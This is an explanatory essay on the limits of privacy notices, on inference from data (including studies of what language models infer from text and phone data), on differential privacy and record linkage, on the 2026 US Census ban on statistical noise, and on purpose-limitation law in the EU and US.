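Notice can help even when hardly anyone reads it. In the early years of the web, American companies did not have to publish a privacy policy, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could enforce any policy they did publish, according to McDonald and Cranor (2008) in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*. The FTC also pursued Cartmanager, a supplier of online shopping software that had secretly rented out customer lists. Cartmanager had no policy of its own, so the FTC argued that it had violated its clients' policies. One journalist or regulator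 who reads a notice can therefore protect everybody it covers. Likewise, the people who wrote to protest against the Lotus and Equifax database helped protect the millions who did not write.

### What readers would have to foresee

McDonald and Cranor are better known for estimating how long it would take to read all these policies. A typical policy on 75 popular websites had about 2,500 words, which takes ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. They estimated that an American internet user visited 1,462 different sites a year, so reading each site's policy once would take about 244 hours. That is 40 minutes a day, at a time when people spent about 72 minutes a day online. Their low and high estimates were 181 and 304 hours. The number of sites is the least certain figure, because the ratings company Nielsen had only weekly and monthly counts, which they had to extrapolate to a year.

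A language model can now summarise a policy in seconds, so reading time matters less. But a summary can only include what the company wrote down, and Chen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the ten platforms they reviewed explicitly disclosed that their AI features reuse people's posts. Even an honest and complete list of the data does not include what somebody could infer from it.

Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, tested whether people can tell for themselves what a language model could infer from a comment. They showed each of 240 American adults four short comments from a synthetic dataset. A model could infer one fact about the writer of each comment, such as age, job or location. One writer said that people had shown more respect for "driving them around" since the writer turned 30, and the model inferred that the writer was a taxi driver. Participants rated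 how likely it was that a model could infer each of eight facts.

On average, participants recognised 48% of the facts that the model could infer. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). Wang and colleagues put chance at 40%, because two of the five points on the rating scale counted as correct and the middle one never did. However, someone who tossed a coin between "likely" and "unlikely" would have scored 50%. Participants did a little better at ruling out facts that the model could not infer, so they were not guessing at random.

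Wang and colleagues then told participants which fact the model could infer and asked them to reword the comment to hide it. Even with this warning, only 28% of their versions prevented the inference, compared with 50% of those ChatGPT wrote from the same information. One participant hid a business degree by changing "MBA" to "my degree", while another deleted "career-wise" and left "MBA" in place. The comments were about invented writers, so people might try harder with their own secrets.

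Showing people inferences about themselves may have more effect. Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, asked 465 American phone users to give an app their location, contacts, calendar and up to ten photos. Two open-weight models then drew five conclusions about each person. The users rated 49% of these accurate and another 17% somewhat accurate. About one in nine conclusions concerned physical or mental health. In one case, a calendar entry for an ultrasound led a model to suggest a pregnancy.

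Just after the experiment, 52% of participants said they would change how they share phone data with apps, and 28% said they would not. These are only stated intentions, and Radway and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have exaggerated their concern to please the researchers. An ordinary permission request names the photos or the calendar without any such demonstration, so users have to imagine what could be inferred from them.

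For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences from the users' own conversations. The users were more curious than distressed, although most disliked at least one inference. They were much less comfortable with advertisers or outside apps using the inferences than with the chatbot's provider doing so. Eighteen willing users are not a representative sample of the public, but their answers suggest that a notice should say who will receive an inference as well as which data it comes from.

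### What a few people reveal about everyone else

Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, argue that even if everybody read and understood every notice, people who refused consent would not be protected, because data from those who consented would reveal facts about them. They call this the "tyranny of the minority". Their example is the American retailer Target, which studied the purchases of customers who had joined its baby shower registry. It then looked for similar purchases in other customers' records to find women who were probably pregnant, including some who had never told the shop.

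One person's refusal makes little difference to what a company can infer. Suppose 1,000 customers with a certain shopping pattern agree to tell a shop whether they are pregnant, and 300 say yes. The shop can then estimate a 30% chance of pregnancy for anyone else with that pattern. If one of the 1,000 had refused, the estimate would have changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the shop could still have applied it to that customer. The margin of error is about three points either way, and asking 4,000 people would only halve it, so the shop has little reason to seek anyone else's consent.

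The Dutch birth forecasts support the argument, because the register model improved very little when it was trained on the records of more than about 100,000 people. If only that many people had let researchers train on their records, the model could still have predicted everyone else's births about as well, provided that the people who agreed were typical.

People who willingly share their data may not be typical. The people who stayed in touch with the Dutch survey were more likely to have a child than the population as a whole, so a rule learned from them alone would predict too many births. Barocas and Nissenbaum accept this limit, saying that consent loses its value as the willing group comes closer to a representative sample. Women who join a baby registry may also shop differently from women who are hiding a pregnancy. Barocas and Nissenbaum do not give a figure for how often Target's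 predictions were right.

The company also needs some information about the person it wants to assess. Target could score customers because it had their purchase histories, and someone who paid cash and had no loyalty card would have left no history to score. Refusing only to answer the sensitive question therefore achieves little. Withholding the ordinary records can still prevent the inference, but most people cannot refuse to give a government their tax returns or a hospital their date of birth.

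Barocas and Nissenbaum still see a role for consent. They compare it with consent in medical research, where an ethics board decides that the risks are reasonable before a patient sees the form. The patient's signature is then one protection among several, whereas a privacy policy is often the only one.

### Inferences that would survive perfect notice

If the city in the payroll example sent Ruth Adler a complete notice, she would learn that her employer could compare her absences with the clinic's visits. She could then pay for a private clinic, if she could afford one, or go without treatment. The notice would not make the match harder, and her employer would still need her payroll record.

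Nadia Clarke would gain more from notice, because she could tell her manager that she is not the fertility patient, though she would have to discuss her fertility at work. Notice generally protects people better against false inferences than against true ones, because they can correct the false ones. False inferences also bothered Radway and colleagues' participants more. They were comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones.

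Notice to one person also doesn't inform the other people in that person's records. In the same study, about a quarter of the inferences were about the user "or someone close to them", and others named a child or partner. One participant objected to an inference about addiction recovery because it could expose someone else, who had not granted the app any permission and would not have seen a permission request.

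For some inferences, it is not obvious who would give notice. For example, a stranger who uses an AI agent to match forum accounts with real names will not notify the account holders first. Barocas and Nissenbaum argue that full advance notice is impossible anyway, because much of the value of large data collections lies in uses nobody has thought of yet.

### When one public body passes records to another

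Government offices usually know in advance that they will share a file, so they can at least give notice. In Romania, the tax authority gave the national health insurer the declared incomes of self-employed people, and the insurer demanded unpaid contributions from them. Smaranda Bara and others went to court, partly because nobody had told them about the transfer.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Persons whose personal data are subject to transfer and processing* (2015), a press release on the judgment in case C-201/14, says that public bodies must inform people before transferring and using their personal data. The Court held that a Romanian law letting public bodies send personal data to the insurer did not count as notice, because it did not define which data they could send. The details appeared only in an agreement between the two offices, and the law's description of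 the data did not mention income.

Kotula (2015), a legal officer at the European Commission writing personally, explains that the tax authority had to tell people about the transfer and the insurer had to tell them what it was doing with the data. But the Romanians had no right to veto the transfer. *No permission needed for public institutions to share personal data* (Agence Europe, 2015) reports that the Court's adviser in the case had concluded their consent was unnecessary. Notice would have given them time to challenge a wrong income figure, but they would still have received a correct bill.

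EU law has since allowed governments to avoid individual notice in some cases. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires organisations that obtain people's data from someone else to tell those people, unless a law expressly provides for obtaining the data and protects people's legitimate interests. According to Lexxion, a legal publisher, a Budapest office relied on this exception when someone complained that it had issued a COVID-19 certificate without properly explaining how it used his data.

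In that case, *Másdi*, the Court ruled in November 2024 that the exception also covers data an office generates itself, as MLex's *EU's top court clarifies information duty under GDPR in Covid certificate case* (2024) reports. A regulator that receives a complaint may check whether the law contains adequate safeguards, according to the ruling's summary in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025). Romania's old law would probably still fail, because it did not mention incomes. But a more explicit law might let an office score benefit claimants without telling each of them, since it generates a score much as it generates a certificate.

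### Notices in the United States

Under the Privacy Act of 1974, a US federal agency must publish a notice for every system of records in which it looks people up by name or number. The notice appears in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and lists whose records the system holds and who may receive them. If the agency plans a new kind of disclosure, it must give the public 30 days to comment. Since 1988, agencies that match files to check people's eligibility for federal benefits have also had to announce the programme 30 days before it starts. Before they cut anyone's benefit, they must normally verify the result and let the person contest it. In the UK, HMRC did not properly verify results or give people a proper chance to contest them when it expanded its travel checks.

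Those rules cover the recent American projects poorly. The rules on matching mainly concern benefits and federal employees, so a check of voters' citizenship arguably falls outside them. The Privacy Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, which excludes nearly everyone on ICE's list of people with final removal orders. In *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3*, Bloch-Wehba (2026) argues that the Act urgently needs wider coverage and independent oversight.

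Notice can also come too late to influence a project. States began checking voters through the expanded SAVE system in May 2025. The Department of Homeland Security published its notice describing the changes on 31 October, so the public could comment on the new use only after about five months of it. A late notice can still help a court or journalist compare what an agency says with what it does, but voters cannot use it to correct an old citizenship record before they are checked.

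### Whether the law covers inferred facts

A right to see one's records is of limited use if it covers only the information a person provided. The Court of Justice of the European Union took a broad view of what counts as sensitive data in C-184/20, a 2022 case from Lithuania. An anti-corruption law there required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of each declaration online, including the name of a spouse or partner. A partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation, even though the name itself is not sensitive.

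The Court held that publishing such a name counts as processing sensitive data, which the GDPR prohibits unless an exception applies. It reasoned that the law could not protect people effectively if it ignored facts that others can learn by comparison or deduction. Read literally, this could cover Adler's absences, but also almost every other record, since nearly anything can reveal something sensitive when combined with the right file. The Lithuanian case involved one name and one obvious inference, so it leaves open how uncertain or remote a deduction can be before the rule no longer applies.

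California's consumer privacy law lets people ask a business what it knows about them. In a March 2022 legal opinion, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, concluded that the answer must include inferences the business has used to build a profile of the person, even if it drew them from public records. The business does not have to reveal trade secrets such as its formula for making the inferences. The opinion does not bind courts, and the law covers businesses, so it would not help a Californian find out what a tax office had inferred.

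Dwork and Mulligan (2013), in *Its Not Privacy Its Not Fair*, note that the Department of Homeland Security gives air travellers to the United States access to their passenger records but not to the rules its screening system uses to make decisions. A traveller can therefore look for a wrong date or a misspelt name, but cannot check whether the system draws a sensible conclusion from correct data.

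## What differential privacy protects and what it leaves open

With differential privacy, the publisher guards against inferences by adding random noise to its statistics, whereas privacy notices leave people to protect themselves. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the definition in 2006, three years after Dinur and Nissim proved how much accurate totals can reveal about the records behind them.

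A method M of producing statistics is ε-differentially private if, for any two files D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Pr is the probability, which depends on the random noise, and e is about 2.718. Changing or blanking one person's record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, so ε (epsilon) sets how strict the guarantee is. At ε = 0.1, no result becomes more than about 11% likelier, while at ε = 10 a result can become about 22,000 times as likely.

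The definition of differential privacy doesn't depend on what a reader already knows, which is its main advantage over older safeguards. In an example from Ganta and colleagues, two hospitals each hid their patients in groups, but an employer could learn more about a patient by comparing the two releases. With differential privacy, each hospital can calculate the most that its own release could add to anyone's knowledge, whatever the other publishes.

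### A count with noise

Suppose the clinics publish the number of city employees who attended the addiction clinic in March. Ruth Adler's manager already knows that exactly 11 of the other employees did. The true count must be 11 or 12, so the manager could tell from an exact figure whether Adler attended.

The clinics therefore add to the count a random number x from the Laplace distribution, whose density is (ε/2) × e^(−ε|x|). The number is equally likely to be positive or negative, and at ε = 1 it lies between −3 and 3 95% of the time. Noise from this distribution is enough to satisfy the definition because one person can change the count by at most 1.

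Suppose the published figure is 12.8. If the true count is 12, the noise was 0.8, and if it is 11, the noise was 1.8. Noise of 0.8 is e^(−0.8) / e^(−1.8) = e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as noise of 1.8. Any published figure of 12 or more favors a count of 12 by this ratio, and any figure of 11 or less favors a count of 11 by the same ratio. A figure of 11.5 is equally likely under either count, so the manager learns nothing from it about which is true.

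If the manager initially thought there was a 1% chance that Adler was a patient, the odds were 1 to 99. The published figure can raise them to at most 2.718 to 99, a probability of 2.718 / (2.718 + 99), or about 2.7%. The table gives the limit for other values of ε and for a manager who initially thought the chance was 50%.

| ε | A suspicion of 1% can rise to | A suspicion of 50% can rise to |
|---|---|---|
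| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 62.2% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 88.1% |
| 5 | 60.0% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

At ε = 10 the noise is smaller than half a person 99.3% of the time, so the manager could round the figure and almost always get the true count.

### Twenty cautious releases

Each new release weakens the protection. Suppose the clinics publish 20 different tables that all reflect Adler's record, each with fresh noise at ε = 0.5. One table can multiply the manager's odds by at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. Twenty can multiply them by at most e^(20 × 0.5) = e^10, the same limit as for a single table at ε = 10. A suspicion of 1% could then rise to 99.6%.

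The manager is very unlikely to get that far. If Adler is a patient, each table has an even chance of reaching the maximum ratio, so the chance that all 20 do is about one in a million. A typical set of 20 tables would raise the manager's suspicion from 1% to about 8%. But an office that promises a limit has to count the worst case and decide in advance which tables are worth part of its total, or "privacy budget". The insurer that updated its lupus count every day would reach ε = 10 in 20 days if each update used 0.5. Republishing an old noisy figure uses none of the budget.

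For the 2020 US census, the Census Bureau used a total ε of 17.14 for the data on people in the tables that states use to draw voting districts. By the arithmetic above, an attacker could in the worst case become nearly certain about a person's record. That attacker would have to know every other record and use every table, which few outsiders could do. In tests of the same method, the reconstruction attack did barely better than random guessing, and Flaxman and Keyes's simulated attacker could find two thirds fewer transgender children. With a privacy budget this large, the evidence that the method protects people comes more from such tests than from the formal guarantee.

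### Why no method can promise more

In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a stronger goal, that nobody should be able to use a statistical database to learn anything about a person that they could not have learned without it. Dwork and Moni Naor showed in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (2010) that no useful database can meet this goal.

Their argument combines the published result with something a reader already knows. Suppose a town is about to publish its residents' average debt, which nobody can guess in advance. A gossip knows only that Adler's debt and that average add up to $31,000, which reveals little about Adler. When the town publishes an average of $9,000, the gossip learns that Adler owes $22,000, even if she doesn't live in the town. The same method works with any secret and any result that readers could not have predicted.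 The full proof also covers noisy results, from which two readers may learn slightly different averages.

Hardly anyone has auxiliary data as convenient as the gossip's, so the proof does not show that ordinary averages are dangerous. But it does rule out Dalenius's goal as a general standard. Differential privacy therefore offers a weaker guarantee, that Adler's own record will barely affect what anyone learns about her.

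Dwork and Aaron Roth illustrate the difference with a smoker in their textbook, *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014). A study finds that smoking causes cancer, so an insurer who knows that a man smokes raises his premium. The study would have reached the same conclusion whether or not he took part.

If a shop estimates a 30% chance of pregnancy from 1,000 willing customers, noise at ε = 1 would usually move the estimate by less than 0.3 points. The shop could still use it to infer pregnancy among women who had told it nothing. Differential privacy does not protect against this "tyranny of the minority", because it is designed to preserve the kind of pattern that Target used.

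Differential privacy also protects families less well than individuals. Suppose a village publishes its number of flu patients, and a family of five either all caught the flu or all escaped it. The family changes the count by five, so noise designed to protect one person at ε = 1 gives them only the protection of ε = 5. A neighbour who thought there was a 1% chance that the family had caught the flu could think it 60% likely after seeing the count. Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala argued in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011) that hiding one person's record does not necessarily hide the evidence that the person left in other people's records.

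### Whether such an inference harms privacy

Christopher Kenny and colleagues showed in *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting* (2021) that they could still predict voters' race from names and addresses after the Census Bureau had added noise to its data. Mark Bun, Dwork and several other computer scientists replied in a blog post, *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021), that the predictions rely on broad patterns, such as which surnames are common in which groups, and work about as well for people who never answered the census. A rule against such predictions would also forbid most statistics, including the finding about smoking.

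People who object to the inference usually point to its consequences. If a shop reveals a woman's pregnancy to her family, she suffers the same harm whether the shop learned the pattern from her data or from other people's. She also could not have prevented it by refusing to take part, which was Barocas and Nissenbaum's criticism of consent.

Both sides accept the same facts but compare the woman's position with different alternatives. Bun and colleagues ask what the shop would have learned if her answers had been missing from its data. Her defenders ask what would have happened if the shop had never applied the pattern to her. The first comparison is the right one for a statistics office deciding whether to publish a table, because the office cannot control what every reader does with the table. That comparison does not settle whether the shop wronged her, because the shop chose to look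 her up.

Differential privacy does distinguish a pattern across many people from a fact about a few. Noise of up to 3 in a count hardly changes a rate based on 1,000 customers, but it can shift a rate based on ten by 30 percentage points. The smaller the group, the more a statement about it reveals about each member, and the more the noise obscures it.

### When one office holds both files

Differential privacy limits what people can learn from published results. Adding noise to the city's published tables does not stop the city official from joining Adler's payroll row to her clinic visits, because the official reads the original records. Differential privacy also would not have hidden any address that the IRS sent to ICE.

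An office could in theory add noise to its answers about individuals, but at ε = 1 it could answer a yes/no question about one person correctly at most 73% of the time. If SAVE had answered states' questions about citizenship with that accuracy, it would have been wrong about more than 17 million of the 65 million voters it checked. Checking eligibility means finding out something about one particular person, which differential privacy is meant to prevent, so the only real choice is whether to allow the check.

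Differential privacy does little for public posts for a similar reason. The writer has already published her original words, with no intermediary to add noise before people read them. She could add noise herself before posting. Survey researchers have done something similar since the 1960s, using a coin toss to decide whether each person answers an embarrassing question truthfully or at random. The errors cancel out over thousands of answers. But a forum post has to make sense by itself, and a strict guarantee would require that any other text be almost as likely as her original to produce the altered post.

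A test on hospital notes shows how quickly this becomes impractical. In *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes*, Miranda, Yan and colleagues (2026) used 102 notes on intensive care patients, about 107,000 words in total. Annotators had marked about 890 of the words (0.83%) as identifying. Two methods replaced each word with a randomly chosen one that tended to have a similar meaning.

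The researchers tried values of ε from 8 to 1,024 and acknowledged that the theoretical guarantee weakens above about 10. These values are not directly comparable with those for the clinics' count, because each word has its own privacy budget and one of the methods also scales the guarantee by how similar two words are. That method hides the difference between near-synonyms better than the difference between unrelated words.

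At ε of 32 or below, the altered notes were of little use for training a model to recognise drugs and disorders. The results were best at around 512, where little of the formal guarantee remained. With one method, more than 70% of the identifying details survived at the highest settings, and about half of those were direct identifiers such as names. At the stricter settings, researchers could not train a model to spot which drug had caused which disorder, because fewer than ten usable examples remained.

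The best results came from having a language model remove identifying details before either method added noise. Only this combination left fewer than 10% of the details in place, and most of those were indirect clues. Much of the reduction came from the language models, since noise alone left far more details behind, but the models alone also missed a substantial share. Miranda and colleagues counted the marked details that survived and did not have an agent try to identify the patients. Wen and Li found that agents often identify people from ordinary phrases that nobody had marked, so a low count might still overstate the protection.

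### Matching records without sharing names

Organisations that want to link their files for research can at least avoid showing each other the names, using what is usually called privacy-preserving record linkage. Each organisation turns its names, addresses and birth dates into codes and sends only the codes to a linkage unit, which looks for matches.

Ordinary encryption is unsuitable because it turns "Eliott" and "Elliott" into codes with nothing in common, and records are full of such variations. The codes have to remain comparable. A common method, which Rainer Schnell and colleagues proposed in 2009, cuts each name into overlapping pairs of letters:

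- Eliott: El, li, io, ot, tt
- Elliott: El, ll, li, io, ot, tt

"Eliott" and "Elliott" share five pairs of adjacent letters. Their similarity is twice the number of shared pairs divided by the total number in both names, or 2 × 5 / (5 + 6) = 0.91. "Elliott" and "Miller" share only "ll", which gives 2 × 1 / (6 + 5) = 0.18. To hide the letters, a secret formula converts each pair into, say, ten positions in a row of 1,000 bits, and sets those bits to 1. "Eliott" then has about 50 bits set to 1 and "Elliott" about 60, of which they share about 50. From these rows, the linkage unit can calculate nearly the same similarity without knowing the formula or seeing a name.

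The properties that make the codes comparable also reveal information about the data they encode. The linkage unit can see which codes are common, and if one surname code appears far more often than any other in an English file, it probably stands for Smith. The unit can also compare the similarities between codes with the similarities between names in a public list. Christen and colleagues note that researchers have developed both attacks on encoded data and defences against them.

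Christen and colleagues were more interested in what people could learn without attacking anything. Research on linking encoded records mostly assumes that the organisations are curious but not malicious, while real projects between government agencies usually assume that everyone is fully trustworthy. Christen and colleagues consider a curious employee, and employees of two organisations who pool what they have received, perhaps without bad intentions. Encoding does not prevent the leak in their HIV example, because the list of matches itself reveals who the patients are. Encoding also means that the linkage unit cannot join the medical and job details, so another party has to see them.

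One proposed defence flips some of the codes' bits at random to provide differential privacy. At ε = 3 per bit, the organisation flips each bit with probability 1 / (1 + e³), or 4.7%. Someone who sees a 1 cannot be sure that it was originally a 1, and that bit satisfies differential privacy. But if the codes of two unrelated surnames each have 50 bits set to 1, they differ in nearly 100 places. The limit for the whole name is therefore closer to ε = 300, which is too high to give meaningful protection.

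Ziyad and colleagues (2026) warn that such noise may protect "the bits but not the people". To give the whole name a limit of ε = 3, the organisation would have to flip each bit about 49% of the time. The codes would then be almost random, and the linkage unit could not match them. If there is little enough noise for the linkage unit to match two codes for the same person, an attacker who has obtained a third code for that person can match it to them too.

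Even a perfectly secret match produces combined records. The researchers who receive them can notice an unusual combination of job, age and illness without seeing a name, so the method protects names during matching but does not limit what someone can infer from the result.

### The 2026 ban at the Census Bureau

On 4 June 2026, the US Commerce Department banned statistical noise at the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Census Bureau, the agency best known for using it. The order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), defines noise infusion as adding random values to a dataset and states that "any use of noise infusion is inconsistent with the Department's policies". The two agencies must prefer "coarsening", which means rounding figures, giving ranges or merging groups and areas. They may withhold figures only as a last resort, when coarsening would break the law or largely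 defeat the purpose of the statistics.

The ban also covers swapping, which protected the 2010 census, and synthetic data, according to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). The order applies only to new official statistics, so the 2020 census tables stay as they are. Outside researchers working in the Bureau's secure data centres may still use noise in their own papers.

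The order names accuracy as a primary objective but gives no evidence that noise had caused harm. According to the Bureau, people had worried that noise made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that Commerce Department spokesperson Kristen Eichamer blamed "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" for undermining confidence, but did not respond when NPR asked for examples. At a statistics conference in August, Bureau officials also said that noise is hard to explain to data users. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) says the officials offered anecdotes in support but no robust research.

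Others had complained earlier. Alabama's Republican officials had sued to block the 2020 method but later dropped the case, and America First Legal, a group co-founded by the White House adviser Stephen Miller, sued in 2025 to force new census results. Muralidhar and Ruggles had complained that the data showed blocks with children but no adults. The Bureau added no noise to the state populations that determine seats in Congress, so the dispute concerns smaller areas and groups.

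But rounding counts to the nearest ten also makes them wrong, by 2.5 on average, compared with 2 for Laplace noise at ε = 0.5. Suppose that 100 blocks each have four Asian residents. Rounding gives zero for every block, so a voting district made up of these blocks gets a total of zero instead of 400. With noise, the errors partly cancel out, and the total will usually be within about 55 of 400. However, the Bureau's real system also removed negative counts, which caused errors that do not cancel.

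Rounding also protects people unevenly. If Adler's manager knows of 11 other patients, the published figure is 10 with or without Adler, because 11 and 12 both round to 10. If the manager knows of 14, the figure is 10 without Adler and 20 with her. Depending on the number of other patients, rounding would hide her completely nine times out of ten and expose her with certainty the tenth time. According to Jarosz and colleagues, officials still allow a random form of rounding, in which a count of 12 might become 10 or 20. Random rounding does not meet the definition either, because a count of exactly 10 never becomes 20. A manager who knows of ten other patients and sees a 20 can be sure that Adler is the eleventh.

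An agency that cannot add noise therefore has to publish less to offer similar protection. The Bureau's acting director, George Cook, said its duty of confidentiality had not changed and covers attempts to reconstruct its records. Officials at the conference also conceded that they could no longer publish some data they had published before, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026). One said that small groups are the hardest to protect and lose the most from the protection.

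Beth Jarosz, of Georgetown University and the Association of Public Data Users, warned that the Bureau might not be able to publish data for counties with only a few hundred people. John Abowd, who led the move to differential privacy as the Bureau's chief scientist, expected coarsening to "drastically" reduce the detail in the 2030 redistricting data and thought most mapmakers would find the result unusable. Both have reasons to defend the old methods, but precedent supports their concerns. The Bureau last published redistricting data without noise in 1980, and Jarosz and colleagues report that those tables had less detail on race, no count of people of voting age, and block figures only for some areas.

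Some critics also see a political motive. Jarosz and colleagues cite leaked planning documents that they read as using the order as a pretext for dropping race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the main 2030 census form. Bureau officials denied that the change had political aims. Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has asked whether the department consulted enough experts and had enough technical evidence. The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce's Order on Disclosure Avoidance* is more sympathetic, and accepts that balancing accuracy against confidentiality is a legitimate policy choice, provided that honest evidence about the methods guides it. A minister can reasonably decide how much risk to accept, but it is harder to see why that decision should rule out a method that might give more accurate figures at the same level of risk.

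The effects have been slow to appear. In August, the Bureau postponed the 2025 figures from the American Community Survey, its large annual survey of households, without giving a new date. It published them on 29 October, the survey's first release under the new policy, as Census State Data Centers (2026) noted. This release is a weak test because its main tables cover only places with at least 65,000 people, and a shorter set covers places with at least 20,000. Small places appear in separate estimates that pool five years of answers. The Census Bureau (2026) said on 4 December that it was working to release these estimates in January 2027. Four of the five years come from data prepared under the old rules, and the first five-year set entirely without noise will be the one for 2029.

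## Limits on the purposes for which records may be combined

Purpose limitation restricts what people may do with records they already hold, so it applies directly to a city official who is allowed to open both the payroll file and the clinic file. Privacy notices and statistical noise do not stop that official from comparing the two.

### The European test

Under Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later use it in a way that is incompatible with them. Article 6(4) lists what the organisation must consider when it wants to use the data for something new:

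- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the setting in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the person
- how sensitive the data are
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards such as encryption

Almost every point would count against the city if it compared Ruth Adler's clinic visits with her absences from work. Treating patients has little to do with managing staff, Adler gave her details to the clinic as a patient, the data concern her health, and she could lose her job. The clinic could probably use the same visit dates to plan its opening hours.

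An organisation can skip the test if the person consents or if a law permits the new use. The law must be a necessary and proportionate way to pursue an aim such as public security, tax collection or social security. Governments can propose such laws themselves, so European disputes over official matching are often about whether the law is good enough. The Romanian rules in the Bara case, for instance, did not properly define which data the tax office could pass on.

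A Dutch law of 2014 was much more detailed but still failed. It let public bodies use a system called System Risk Indication (SyRI) to combine up to 17 categories of data, including tax, benefit, debt, housing and education records, and look for likely fraud. An intermediary replaced the names with codes, joined the files and compared them with a risk model. The ministry then received the decoded records of the people the model had flagged.

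The Hague District Court ruled in February 2020 that the law behind SyRI, the Dutch government's fraud-detection system, violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology to do it. But the government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so nobody outside could check whether the intrusion was proportionate or whether the system singled out poor and migrant neighbourhoods. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. But several cities had already run projects with it before the ruling, and in 2024 the Dutch parliament passed another law that allows partnerships against fraud and organised crime to pool data.

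In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reviewed laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let the police run automated analysis on data they already held. Hesse's police used software from the American company Palantir for thousands of searches a year, while Hamburg's police had not yet started using automated analysis.

German law already restricted the reuse of police data. Police may generally reuse data for the task they collected it for. To use it for another purpose, they need grounds that would justify collecting it again by equally intrusive means. The court held that automated analysis is a further intrusion with a weight of its own, even if each reuse respects those limits. Software can generate new knowledge about a person by linking files, and the result may come close to a full profile. Police files also contain data on many people who are not suspects, such as witnesses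 and victims.

The court therefore ruled that lawmakers must either restrict the data and methods so that the analysis reveals less, or allow broad analysis only where facts already point to a specific danger to something as important as life or liberty. It was particularly concerned about self-learning systems, because officers may be unable to tell how such a system reached its result. The court struck down Hamburg's law before anyone had used it and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own.

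This reasoning fits the school and tax files, neither of which revealed anything about who had changed religion, though together they showed who had. A rule applied to each file and each reuse separately would have allowed both.

### The American rules

The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids a federal agency to disclose a person's record to anyone, including another agency, without that person's written consent, with about a dozen exceptions. One covers the agency's own employees who need the record to do their jobs. Another covers a "routine use", which the Act defines as a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. An agency creates a routine use by announcing it in the Federal Register, so in practice it judges compatibility itself unless someone challenges it in court.

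Courts have disagreed about how close the two purposes must be. In *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service* (1989), a federal appeals court required a concrete relationship between them and rejected a routine use that the navy had relied on to tell a reservist's civilian employer about an investigation of him. In a 1993 case about the Postal Service, another appeals court thought it was enough that the purposes did not conflict.

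The 1988 computer matching law requires agencies to sign an agreement before certain matches, stating the purpose, the legal authority, the expected results and when they will destroy the data. A board of the agency's own senior officials must approve the agreement, which expires after 18 months unless the board extends it for up to a year. Many law enforcement and statistical matches are exempt.

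Secrecy laws for particular records are stricter. The tax code makes return information confidential and lists who may receive it and on what terms. Thomson Reuters' *Members of Congress Tell Court IRS Unlawfully Gave ICE Bulk Addresses* traces the statute to the Watergate scandal of the 1970s. Census law bars the Census Bureau from using people's answers for anything except statistics, and employees who reveal them face up to five years in prison.

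Congress can also suspend such a law, as it did for the census in 1942 under wartime powers. Margo Anderson and William Seltzer reported in 2007 that the Census Bureau then gave the Treasury the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area.

### Five American disputes

Since 2025, courts have applied these laws to the access DOGE gained and to the sharing of records for immigration enforcement and voter checks.

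| Records | Access or sharing began | First block by a court | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal personnel files | January 2025 | February 2025, suspended in April; again in June 2025 | Ruled unlawful in October 2026; remedy undecided |
| Social Security files | Early 2025 | Spring 2025, lifted in June 2025 | Block overturned in April 2026; case continues |
| Tax addresses | August 2025 | November 2025 | Block upheld in September 2026 |
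| Medicaid files | By July 2025 | August 2025 | Basic details allowed since January 2026, with limits |
| Voter checks through SAVE | May 2025 | June 2026 | Supreme Court let the checks resume |

In all five, officials had obtained the records before a court intervened.

**Personnel files.** The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps records on tens of millions of federal employees, retirees and job applicants. When it opened them to DOGE staff, unions sued to end the access and, as EFF explained when the judge first ruled in their favour, to have DOGE delete the records it had obtained. In a separate case, a Maryland judge had already barred OPM in February 2025 from disclosing the plaintiffs' records to DOGE. An appeals court suspended the follow-up order in April and, as Mealey's *Mandate Issued In Unions’ DOGE Data Access Case After Rehearing Denied* (2026) reports, later overturned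 it.

OPM later argued that the case was pointless because by then only five DOGE staff still worked there, none had access, and the agency had tightened its procedures. Judge Denise Cote replied that the agency could drop those procedures as soon as the case ended, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Must Face Lawsuit Over DOGE Data Access*.

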